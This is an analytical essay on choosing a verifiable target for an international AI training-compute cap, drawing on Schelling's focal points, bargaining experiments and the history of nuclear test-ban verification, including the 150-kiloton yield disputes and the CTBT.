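# Focal points and bright lines in choosing a dangerous-capability target for an AI training cap

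## What a focal point is and what a target for a training cap must do

A training cap is an agreed limit above which governments forbid training an AI model or require permission for it. During training, a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. For the most capable models, this takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. One country could adopt a cap alone, but a country that fears falling behind will want its rivals to accept the same cap, so states that do not trust each other soon need to agree on one.

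Those states have to settle which danger the cap is meant to prevent, such as superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions differ), and the quantity or ability at which the cap takes effect. The word "target" can mean either, and the two may differ. Governments that fear superintelligence have no way to measure it in advance, so they may define the cap by something they can measure, as a proxy for the danger.

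The best-known proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, the speed at which a chip or a cluster of chips performs these operations. A cap on training compute limits the total, whatever the speed. A cluster that sustains 10²⁰ FLOP/s reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and a cluster a tenth as fast reaches the same total in just under four months.

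A bright line is a rule whose breach observers can recognise from a few plain facts, with little room for judgement. A ban on training any model with more than a set number of FLOP comes close to being a bright line. A ban on dangerously capable models more directly targets what everybody wants to prevent, but it is not a bright line.

Nobody knows at what number of operations a model becomes dangerous, and there may be no such number, because capability rises by degrees and depends on data and technique as well as on compute. Research can rule out some limits as needlessly low or recklessly high, but that still leaves a wide range in which many limits would work about equally well. Two governments that both want a cap may therefore fail to get one merely because they cannot agree on which of these limits to use. Experiments also suggest that uncertainty about where a threshold lies itself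 makes groups cooperate less.

### Meeting without a plan

The standard account of how people settle such questions comes from *The Strategy of Conflict*, which the American economist Thomas Schelling published in 1960. In the later edition, Schelling (1980) starts with a man who loses his wife in a department store when they have not agreed on a place to meet. Asking himself where she would like to go does not help, because she will go wherever she expects him to go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go, and so on. They can escape this regress by choosing a place so obvious that each can be sure the other finds it obvious too.

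Schelling put puzzles of this kind to an informal sample of people. In one, they had to meet somebody in New York City without having agreed on a place or time and with no way to communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everybody chose noon. The respondents were in New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain why they chose the station. In another puzzle, people could name any sum of money and keep it if everyone named the same sum. Of 41 people, 12 said a million dollars, and only three named a sum that was not a power of ten.

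A focal point is an outcome that the parties expect each other to settle on because it stands out, when several outcomes would do. Whether an outcome stands out depends much more on its being the only one of its kind than on its merit. One of Schelling's maps showed a single house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. What stands out also depends on who is looking. Schelling remarks that mathematicians lost in an irregular area might head for its centre of gravity, but ordinary people will not.

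### Two states and two lines

Unlike the parties discussed so far, states choosing a cap do not all want the same thing. Schelling calls this situation tacit bargaining when the states cannot talk freely. The simplest case has two states and two candidate lines, A and B. The payoffs below are made up for illustration, and each cell lists State 1's payoff first.

| | State 2 adopts line A | State 2 adopts line B |
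|---|---|---|
| State 1 adopts line A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| State 1 adopts line B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

State 1 prefers A and State 2 prefers B, but both prefer either outcome to a mismatch. If both choose A, or both choose B, neither gains by switching alone, because its payoff would drop to zero. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one over the other. Each state's best choice depends entirely on what it expects the other to do. State 1 should choose A if it thinks State 2 is more than 40 percent likely to do so. State 2, which likes A less, should choose A only if it thinks State 1 is more than 60 percent likely to do so.

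Now suppose that A is a round number or a line from an earlier treaty, and B is neither. The payoffs stay the same, but State 2 has reason to expect State 1 to choose A, and to think that State 1 expects State 2 to choose A too. Once State 2 is more than 60 percent confident that State 1 will choose A, its best choice is also A, even though it prefers B and nobody has persuaded it that A is fair.

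Schelling ran this game with coins and dollars. If both players said "heads", A got $3 and B got $2; if both said "tails", the prizes were reversed; if they differed, neither got anything. Sixteen of the 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 B's, even though B's earned more from tails. Schelling considered this substantially better than chance, but on his figures a randomly drawn pair would match only about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses. A stronger convention, alphabetical order, improved on chance by much more. Three players, each holding one of the letters A, B and C, had to write the letters in the same order, with the largest prize for the player whose letter came first. Most wrote ABC, including most of the C's, and on those figures about 55 percent of trios would agree on it, compared with 1 in 36 trios agreeing if they ordered the letters at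 random.

### Stopping places

Schelling was interested in war, and his most useful example here is poison gas, which the main belligerents in Europe did not use on the battlefield in the Second World War. They could have observed a partial limit, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence, only from shells and aircraft, or only after a warning. Some of these limits might have affected the two sides more evenly. But a rule allowing "some gas" would have required them to agree on how much, where and under what circumstances, and neither side could count on the other to arrive at the same answers. A rule of "no gas" avoided those questions. Because the two sides had little chance to negotiate, and one failed attempt was perhaps enough to ruin the prospects for any limit, it was close to the only rule that each could expect the other to have thought of.

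In a later passage, extracted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling argued that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 does not by itself explain the belligerents' restraint. In his account, the protocol gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to, and the threat of gas in return enforced it. A training cap likewise needs both a conspicuous line and a separate force that holds states to it.

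The same reasoning explains why concessions stop where they do. A negotiator who has been demanding 60 percent can fall back to 50 and hold firm, but one who falls back to 49 has, in Schelling's phrase, "hit the skids", and the other side will expect further concessions. Later writers call such a stopping place a Schelling fence, a line on a slippery slope that people defend because there is no comparable place to stop below it. Crossing the line slightly need not make things much worse in itself. A government that lets one developer exceed a training cap by 5 percent has perhaps done little direct harm, but it will struggle to explain to the next developer why 10 percent is too much.

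Two sides can settle on a natural boundary for the same reason. In another of Schelling's games, two commanders each had to choose a line on a map to send their troops to, without communicating, and they avoided a clash only if they chose the same line. Most players in both roles chose the river. The 15 who didn't drew 14 different lines. A road might have worked just as well, but the map had several roads and only one river.

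Schelling concluded from cases like these that limits in war "have to be qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous." Everybody can see the break between using nuclear weapons and not using them, but there is no such break between one size of nuclear weapon and a slightly larger one, so he doubted that armies could keep to a limit on size. His conclusion should worry anyone who hopes to cap training at a number, because training compute is also continuous.

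One objection is that Schelling was writing there about limits that enemies find by manoeuvre, without negotiating, whereas diplomats negotiating a training cap can talk and can agree on any number they like, however precise. Does prominence still matter when the parties can talk?

Schelling thought that focal points also matter when the parties can talk, though less. In most negotiations, there is a range of outcomes that both sides would prefer to no deal. Within that range, each side knows the other could be pushed further, so the talks end only at a point from which neither expects the other to retreat. Neither side has a reason to stand firm at an arbitrary point, but at a conspicuous one it can at least ask, "If not here, where?" Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) restate another of his arguments, which works backwards from a deadline, in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*,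 a review of the laboratory evidence. At the last moment before the deadline, there is no time to reply, so the parties are in the same position as if they could not talk. Whatever would stand out to them then also influences the earlier talks.

Schelling offered round numbers as evidence. He observed that a car salesman whose "rock-bottom" price is $2,507.63 is pleading to be relieved of the $7.63. When governments argued over formulas for funding UNRRA, the relief agency that the Allies set up during the Second World War, they settled on a flat 1 percent of gross national product. Several oil-producing countries in the Middle East agreed to a 50-50 split of royalties within a few years of each other, each new deal copying the last. These are anecdotes, and Schelling himself notes that 1 percent was also what the United States wanted, so a focal point can be a strong party's preference that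 also looks tidy. Still, the cases suggest that negotiators can make a number work as a boundary if it is round enough or if someone has used it before. For training compute, the natural candidates are powers of ten, but there are several of them, and more than one already has proposals attached.

What stands out also depends on how the problem is posed. Schelling asked two players with incomes of $100 and $150 to cover a $25 tax between them without communicating. Any division would have worked, but most players chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most split the tax evenly. He concluded that much of the skill in bargaining goes into setting the stage before formal talks begin. Delegations that arrive with tables of training runs sorted by FLOP will tend to see a compute figure as the obvious place to stop, while those that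 have spent a year reading tests of what models can do may see a particular ability that way.

### What unequal payoffs do

Schelling's samples were small and, by his own account, unscientific. The economists Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich ran a more careful test and stated the result in their title, *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008).

According to the instructions in Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*, students in a class played once, for real money, against an anonymous classmate. Each chose X or Y. X is the more prominent label, just as heads is more prominent than tails. If their choices differed, neither got anything. In the equal version, a match on either letter paid both players $5. In the unequal versions, a match on X paid Player 1 $5 and Player 2 a larger prize of $5.10, $6 or $10, and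 a match on Y paid the reverse. Isoni and colleagues report the results. The matching rate is the chance that two players drawn at random would make the same choice.

| Larger prize (the smaller is always $5) | Players choosing X | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|
| $5 (equal payoffs) | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 | 48% | 47% |

A ten-cent gap between the two players' prizes was enough to reduce coordination to 38 percent, which is worse than the players would have done by tossing coins. At that gap, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than the players whom it disfavoured, so the two groups often failed to match. With gaps of $1 and $5, they often failed to match because most players in both roles chose the option with the larger prize for themselves.

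This counts against the idea that states will rally to a training cap because it is conspicuous. Any line will suit some states better than others, and each state will know how it is affected. Even a uniform ceiling, which looks like an equal split, constrains a country with the largest clusters today but may not constrain one that is two years behind, or may keep that country in second place.

Higher stakes may not help states coordinate when they prefer different outcomes. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the stakes in their experiment from a tenth of the basic payoffs to three times as much. Larger stakes led more players to coordinate on the prominent label when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when payoffs were unequal. Tripling a payoff of a few dollars is a much smaller change than putting national survival at risk, so the result does not settle how governments would behave.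 But the argument that AI is too dangerous for states to quarrel over the position of a line relies on an effect that the experiment did not find with unequal payoffs, which is the case that matters here.

A better reason for hope is that these players could not communicate. Isoni and colleagues also describe a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, with prizes of 600 and 200 points and the same conflict of interest. Without communication, the two players reached the outcome preferred by one of them, Row, in 19 percent of cases. When Row could send a single non-binding message beforehand, they reached it in 96 percent. Much of the failure to coordinate therefore seems to come from the lack of communication. In that experiment, however, only Row could send a message, whereas in a negotiation both sides can announce that they will hold out for the outcome they prefer.

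A situation can also have more than one focal point. In a 1992 study covered by the same review, experimenters randomly dealt four aces between two players, who could share £10 if they pooled them. Among players with two aces, 95 percent demanded £5. When the deal was uneven, some players demanded an equal split and others a share proportional to their aces. Of the players with one ace, 48 percent demanded £5 and 33 percent £2.50. Of those with three aces, 52 percent demanded £5, 12 percent £7.50, and 24 percent £6, a round number in between. States negotiating a cap could disagree in the same way, with one pointing to equal treatment and another to what each side would be giving up.

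### Bargaining over an agreement that will last

A training cap might have to last for decades, whereas a laboratory game is over in minutes. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that a longer time horizon can make a deal easier to enforce but harder to reach. States that will deal with each other for a long time have more to lose by cheating. Political scientists call this the shadow of the future, and many of them took it to be good for cooperation in general. But states have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and the longer it will last, the more it is worth holding out for a better one.

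His model has two phases. In the first, two states face two possible deals and each waits for the other to give in, while both bear the cost of having no agreement. In the second they carry out the deal in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better for the moment by cheating, although both prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating. Let the better deal be worth x to State 1 and the worse one y, with 1 − x and 1 − y the corresponding values for State 2. Let c₁ and c₂ be what the two states lose per year without agreement, and let r be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future benefits. A low r means a long shadow of the future. Whenever the states do not agree at once, the expected delay is

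(x − y) / ( r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)] ).

Because r is in the denominator, the delay grows without bound as r approaches zero. In Fearon's example, x = 1, y = 0, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10 percent, so winning the argument is worth 20 percent more than losing it. The expected delay is then one year, and the states reach agreement within that year about 63 percent of the time. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the same formula gives five years. Patient states care more about the better deal's long-term benefits and mind waiting less.

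Real negotiators can usually propose a compromise, and Fearon finds that bargaining theory gives no clear answer on whether the result holds when they can. Models that allow any offer tend to predict immediate agreement if both sides have full information. If each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, the waiting can persist, because a state can show that it needs a deal less by holding out. Fearon also mentions that salient focal points of the kind Schelling described might speed up agreement. A line that stands out gives both sides fewer alternatives worth waiting for.

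An expiry date may make a cap easier to agree on, since in Fearon's model states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a short time. But if Schelling is right about precedent, the first number will influence every later negotiation, and a government that expects this will fight over a two-year figure as if it were permanent.

Fearon also predicts that states have no reason to bargain seriously when they doubt that they could monitor any deal. They should then discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague agreements for other political purposes, or not negotiate at all. Vague language in a communiqué on AI may result more from a shared suspicion that nobody could check more precise terms than from poor drafting.

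### Keeping to the line

In the game with lines A and B, a state that has settled on A has no motive to leave it. Under a training cap, however, a state may gain a great deal by secretly training past the cap while its rival holds back, so compliance needs a separate explanation. The figures below are again illustrative.

Let g be a state's gain from cheating, L its loss if the other parties catch it, and p the probability that they do. The state complies when p × L is at least g. To catch a cheat, somebody has to detect the act, and then the other parties have to recognise it as a breach. If d is the probability of detection and q is the probability that the other parties recognise a detected act as a breach, then p = d × q.

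Suppose g = 30, L = 100 and d = 0.5. Under a bright line, the parties nearly always recognize a breach when they see one, so suppose q is 0.9. Then p is 0.45 and the expected loss from cheating is 45, so the state complies. Now suppose the inspectors and satellites stay the same but the rule is vague, so that governments looking at the same facts agree on a breach only 40 percent of the time. With q at 0.4, p falls to 0.2 and the expected loss to 20, so the state cheats. To restore compliance through better detection alone, the parties would have to raise d from 0.5 to 0.75. If q drops below 0.3, even certain detection is not enough.

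A vague target also harms states that keep to the cap, because others may punish them for breaches they did not commit. If the risk of this is f, compliance carries an expected loss of f × L, and a state complies only if (p − f) × L is at least g. With p at the bright-line figure of 0.45 and f at 0.2, (p − f) × L is 25. This is less than g, which is 30, so the state does better by cheating.

This arithmetic leaves out time, and time matters if a secret training run can pay off quickly. Fearon's condition for enforcement brings it in. Let a be what a state gains per year by cheating while the other side complies, z what the deal is worth to it per year, c what it loses per year once cooperation has collapsed, and Δ the lag before the other side detects the cheating and responds. If a single detected breach ends cooperation for good, the state complies when

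r × Δ ≤ ln[ (a + c) / (a − z) ].

Under Fearon's formula, with illustrative values of a 10 percent discount rate, z = 0.5, c = 1 and a = 2, the agreement can survive a lag of nearly seven years. If a is 10 instead, the tolerable lag shrinks to about eighteen months. The formula also implies that lopsided deals are fragile, because a state with a smaller z is tempted to break the agreement sooner. A line that negotiators choose for its prominence may therefore fail later because one side got so little from it.

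Lawyers have long approached the question of how vague a law can be by distinguishing rules from standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), an economic analysis of the choice between them, separates the two by when the law gets its content. A rule, such as a ban on driving above 90 kilometres an hour, has its content before anyone acts. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its content afterwards, when a judge decides whether a driver's speed was reasonable for the road and the weather. The drawback of a rule is that it forbids some harmless acts and permits some harmful ones, which lawyers call over- and underinclusiveness. A compute cap, for example, would stop a very large model that is good only at forecasting the weather, but allow a smaller one that a clever developer had made dangerous.

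A standard such as "no dangerously capable model" fits better if somebody can apply it, as courts do inside a country. Rival powers may have no court that both accept, in which case each government applies the standard to its own conduct and to the other's. In the terms of the example, q falls and f rises.

A rule need not be a bright line. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed that content is. A treaty could contain a formula that combined training compute, data quality, later fine-tuning and the number of copies in use. This would be a rule because everything is fixed in advance, but not a bright line, because a foreign government would need many facts, most of them secret, to tell whether anyone had broken it. Each extra term might make the formula a better proxy for danger while giving the parties one more thing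 to dispute.

### Three tests

Three questions apply to any candidate target, whether it is a broad goal, a number or an ability.

1. Can rivals agree on it? A target has a better chance if it stands out from its neighbours, so that each side can expect the other to stop there. How unequally it falls on the parties matters at least as much, given what ten cents did to the students.

2. Can they monitor it? This requires that other states can detect the forbidden act, that they can recognise it as a breach when they see it, and that they can do both before the cheating has paid off.

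3. Can governments defend it publicly? A cap gives up benefits that companies and voters can see, and the pressure to raise it will come in small steps. Ministers will have to explain to people who have read no technical papers why the line is here and not a little higher. Schelling suspected that public opinion, too, looks for a simple qualitative reason. That a figure is round may be enough for two tired delegations at the end of a long night, but a parliament will want to hear what lies on the other side of it.

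## Nuclear test bans: a limit by place, by yield and at zero

The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades trying to agree on a limit to nuclear testing, each assuming that the other would cheat if it could. They discussed or adopted a limit on the strength of the tremor a test caused, a ban on testing in certain places, a limit on the size of the explosion and, with the rest of the world, a ban on all nuclear explosions.

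At the start of the test-ban talks, in the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 160 to 170 manned stations and ten ships, backed by on-site inspections, could detect and identify explosions as small as one to five kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 13.) According to *Nuclear Test Bans*, the National Academies' history of the negotiations, American scientists then reported that the smallest explosion the network could tell from an earthquake was about twice as large as the Geneva experts had thought. They also calculated that a country could cheat by setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity, which would weaken the signal a hundredfold or more. This is known as decoupling. The Soviet delegation saw these findings as an American excuse for avoiding an agreement.

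### A line where the instruments gave out

Early in 1960, the United States proposed to ban only the tests that the planned network could verify. These included all tests in the atmosphere and under water, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. Each unit of magnitude means seismic waves ten times as large. The Americans set the threshold in magnitude because they hoped to avoid arguments over how many kilotons had caused a given tremor, which depends on the rock and on whether the explosion took place in a cavity.

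The choice of 4.75 depended partly on the instruments and partly on politics. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told a meeting in January 1960 that the scientists could readily apply their definition of magnitude down to 4.25. He handed out estimates for several possible thresholds, including the figures below. The counts are apparently yearly, and the yields are for rock like that at one Nevada test.

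| Threshold magnitude | Soviet earthquakes above it | Of these, events the network could not identify | Equivalent yield, kilotons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 32 | 3 | 110 |
| 5.00 | 59 | 8 | 43 |
| 4.75 | 105 | 25 | 19 |
| 4.50 | 185 | 95 | 8 |
| 4.25 | 335 | 245 | 3.3 |

None of these rows stands out. Kistiakowsky's group recommended a threshold of 4.75 partly because the American test Blanca had registered at that magnitude, which gave them a definite reference point. A higher threshold would have made it harder to justify monitoring stations in the Soviet Union, and a lower one would have required more inspections and made decoupling more tempting. Douglas Dillon, the acting Secretary of State, saw no great difference between 4.75 and 4.85. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission preferred 5 but would accept 4.75.

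People at the same meeting foresaw most of the proposal's weaknesses. Dillon pointed out that a state could legally test a 30-kiloton bomb in a cavity, because the rule would limit the seismic signal rather than the explosion itself. He also wanted to promise the public that the threshold would come down as detection improved, but the Defense Secretary objected that this would make the first offer look too lax. Somebody else warned that Moscow might ask for a halt to the smaller tests as well. Moscow soon did, proposing a five-year moratorium on tests below magnitude 4.75 while the two sides did joint research.

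The two sides also disagreed about how large an explosion the magnitude 4.75 limit allowed. The American interpretation of the test data put it at 10 kilotons or more without decoupling, and the Soviet interpretation put it at about two. Eisenhower accepted the idea of a temporary moratorium below the line, but the talks stalled after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. President Kennedy revived the proposal the next year, without success.

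### Air, sea and space

By early 1963, the remaining dispute was over the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. Kennedy wanted seven and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but apparently neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. That July, their negotiators set underground testing aside and agreed in only ten days on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

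This line required no number. Like "no gas", it separated things that differ in kind, and each side could watch for breaches with its own instruments, so the treaty contained no inspections. It was also easy to defend publicly, because it addressed the fallout that people feared. Its one less clear-cut part was a rule that underground tests must not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Underground tests sometimes leaked by accident, and the Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule. A dispute over whether a superpower had resumed testing bombs in the air would have been much more serious.

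But the location of a nuclear test is a poor proxy for what weapons designers learn from it. Both superpowers kept developing weapons through underground tests, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had backed the treaty only after Kennedy's administration promised them that underground testing would continue. Agreeing on an easy limit can also weaken political pressure for a better one. With the fallout gone, public pressure for a complete ban faded, and serious talks on one did not resume for 14 years.

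### 150 kilotons, read in two ways

The next test ban set a numerical limit on yield. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had a summit planned for mid-1974, but their main arms treaty was not ready and Nixon was in trouble over Watergate. They agreed to ban underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, more than eleven times the yield at Hiroshima. The National Academies' history explains the figure as high enough to avoid verification problems and to let both sides continue a significant amount of testing. Critics said the limit was so high that it was meaningless.

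Neither side could measure the other's yields directly. They had to infer them from magnitude, using a formula fitted to explosions of known size, and the right formula differs from place to place. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give the two that matter here. With m for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, they are:

- Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y
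- Nevada, the American test site: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

If the Soviet Union tested a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk, the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ 150, or about 6.08. An American analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that reading would get log₁₀ Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81, or about 2.67, which means a yield of about 465 kilotons. The legal test would appear to be about three times the limit. By the same method, any Soviet test larger than about 44 kilotons would look like a violation.

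The difference comes from the rock. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains that hot and perhaps partly molten rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath the Soviet site transmits it well. Analysts can allow for this by subtracting a correction from Soviet magnitudes before applying the Nevada formula, and the dispute was over how large that correction should be.

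Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* that the US government had known since the early 1970s that it needed a correction, admitted this only in 1977, and then chose one that was too small. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2. With no correction, Evernden and Marsh's Nevada formula gives a yield of 631 kilotons for that magnitude. Subtracting the government's correction of 0.2 from the magnitude gives 355 kilotons, and subtracting the 0.45 that they favoured for Semipalatinsk gives 173. The same test could therefore look like a flagrant breach or a marginal one, depending on a difference of 0.25 in the correction.

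A figure of 173 kilotons is still above the limit of 150, and Evernden and Marsh allowed that a few Soviet tests may have slightly exceeded it. Measurement error could also explain the figure. Under the uncertainty that the US government usually cited, a test of exactly 150 kilotons would be measured at between 75 and 300 kilotons 95 percent of the time, and about half of all tests at the limit would seem to exceed it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons. About as many American tests seemed too large when analysts applied the same methods to them. The two governments had also agreed that "one or two slight unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. The Reagan administration nevertheless told Congress in 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation", a charge that was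 probably false on this evidence.

The treaty's partial remedy was for each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions at each test site. This exchange was due only on ratification, which the US Senate withheld partly because it did not trust the yield estimates. Even with the exchange, neither side would have had an independent way to check the yields the other reported.

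They broke this circle in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. American scientists measured an explosion at Semipalatinsk, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. The American method, called CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole drilled parallel to the one that held the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists could calculate the yield from the speed of the crushing without knowing how the rock under the site carried seismic waves. Seismologists could then compare that yield with the tremor recorded far away. The two governments then negotiated a new protocol on verification and ratified the treaty in 1990, sixteen years after signing it.

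There was a similar argument over India's tests of May 1998, this time about whether a state had exaggerated the yield of its bombs. Western seismologists applied the Semipalatinsk formula to the seismic signal. The Indian physicist Sikka (2009) replied in *On Yields of May 11, 1998 Indian explosions* that the formula did not fit the Indian site and that the true yield was about 60 kilotons.

### Zero, and the space just above it

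A complete ban seems to avoid all this, because nobody has to choose a yield limit. During talks on the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the nuclear powers at first suggested exemptions for very small tests, with limits ranging from a few pounds of TNT equivalent to a hundred tons or more. Each limit suited the state that proposed it. France and the United States gave up their exemptions in August 1995, and zero became the only figure all five recognised nuclear powers could accept. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

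The treaty bans any nuclear explosion but does not define one. Negotiators in the 1970s had already postponed that question, since laboratories can run useful experiments that release no more energy than a few pounds of explosive. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), describes the five powers' shared understanding that the ban covers any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. It therefore permits subcritical experiments, which produce no such reaction, and forbids hydronuclear tests, which do, even if they release very little energy.

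That line is sharp for a physicist inside the tunnel, but the two experiments may look the same from outside the country. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), Floyd said that the treaty's monitoring network, which the CTBTO runs, can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Under a limit of zero, any explosion that other states identify is plainly a breach, but they may not detect a small one. The treaty provides for short-notice inspections to fill this gap, but only once it is in force. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) counted 179 ratifications by September 2026, but the treaty still lacked required ratifications from several states, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

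This gap has now led to a serious accusation. On 6 February 2026, the US official Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. He added that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to invent excuses for American testing. In October 2025, President Trump had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that some listeners thought he meant missiles.

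Outsiders could not confirm or rule out the alleged test. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) reported that the network had recorded two seismic events 12 seconds apart, both far below the size at which it can identify a nuclear test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive for or against the American claim. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) wrote that there could have been an explosion too small for the network, an explosion that its data centre missed, or no event at all.

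Such a signal proves little. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that American officials put its magnitude at about 2.75. The yield formulas probably don't hold for explosions that small, but if they did, the yield would be about 5 tonnes of TNT in Semipalatinsk rock and about 36 tonnes in Nevada rock. If a cavity had weakened the signal a hundredfold, or two units of magnitude, the yield could have been about 2.5 kilotons in Semipalatinsk rock or more than 10 kilotons in Nevada rock. The signal could also have come from a small earthquake.

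No government has openly broken the limit of zero since North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2017. Kimball said in September 2026 that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though he believed it was still exploring the option. On 30 September, the United States set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). In November, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised on-site inspection in Namibia, and Floyd said in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that he was worried by states that consider returning to testing.

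### What an inspector also sees

States often refuse better monitoring, even though it would seem to be the answer. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), trace this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough of a state's arms to assure its rival that it is complying, but the same information may help the rival attack it or gain a military advantage. If reassuring one side takes more monitoring than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement, even when both would be better off with fewer weapons.

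A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a state gains 30 by cheating and loses 100 if caught, and other states recognise 90 percent of the breaches they detect as breaches. To deter it, they must detect at least a third of breaches. If each yearly inspection adds five percentage points to the chance of detection, they need seven inspections. But if the agreement is worth 20 to the inspected state and each inspection exposes secrets worth 4, that state will accept five at most, so no number of inspections satisfies both sides. They could still reach a deal with a method that detected more per visit or exposed less.

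Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, in the competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. The test-ban talks partly fit this pattern. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three inspections in July 1963, saying the West would use them to spy, and the treaty that followed required none. But this may have been a pretext, and domestic politics had also kept Kennedy from lowering his demand to five inspections. By the late 1980s, Soviet leaders were letting American scientists set up seismic stations near Semipalatinsk, so how much exposure a state will tolerate can change with its politics.

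To get around the trade-off, Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, suggested in 2023 that the United States, Russia and China observe each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. A detector could show whether a chain reaction had occurred and, if carefully designed, would reveal little else about the weapon. Inspectors of AI data centres would similarly need a way to confirm how much training has taken place without learning a developer's methods or copying its models.

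### From explosions to training runs

The history of the 150-kiloton limit suggests that states should agree on how to measure something before they rely on a limit for it, and should test the method together. Governments could disagree about whether training compute includes abandoned runs or the computing used to generate training data, even though counting compute sounds simpler than inferring yield from a tremor. If they leave such questions until after ratification, they risk a dispute like the one over Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk.

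Decoupling also shows that a limit on a proxy rewards anyone who can reduce the proxy without reducing the danger. A tester does this with a cavity, and a developer might do it with a more efficient algorithm. The tester must build a new cavity for each large test, whereas anyone who learns the algorithm can use it. A kiloton is as destructive today as it was in 1974, but models trained with the same amount of compute become more capable over time, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges while proposing a cap on training compute.

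The limit by place was the easiest to police, and it has a rough counterpart in AI. Scher and colleagues would ban large groups of AI chips outside monitored facilities. Inspectors could then treat an undeclared cluster as a breach without first working out what it was training.

A limit of zero is much harder to copy for AI training. Governments could give up nuclear explosions because hardly anyone needed them except to test weapons. Even so, peaceful explosions caused years of trouble. The Soviet Union wanted them for projects such as diverting rivers, and a device for digging a canal could also be used to test a weapon. In 1976 the two superpowers applied the same 150-kiloton limit to individual peaceful explosions and provided for observers at the largest group explosions. Most AI training has a peaceful purpose, so banning all of it would forbid much that voters want.

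The comparison fails most seriously on detection. A nuclear explosion happens at one place and one moment, and it sends a signal through the Earth that foreign stations may record. A gain in capability, by contrast, can build up over months of training, continue through later adjustments to a finished model, or go unnoticed until somebody tries the model on a new task. Outsiders may be able to observe the chips and the electricity use, which would tell them that training is under way but not what the model has learned.

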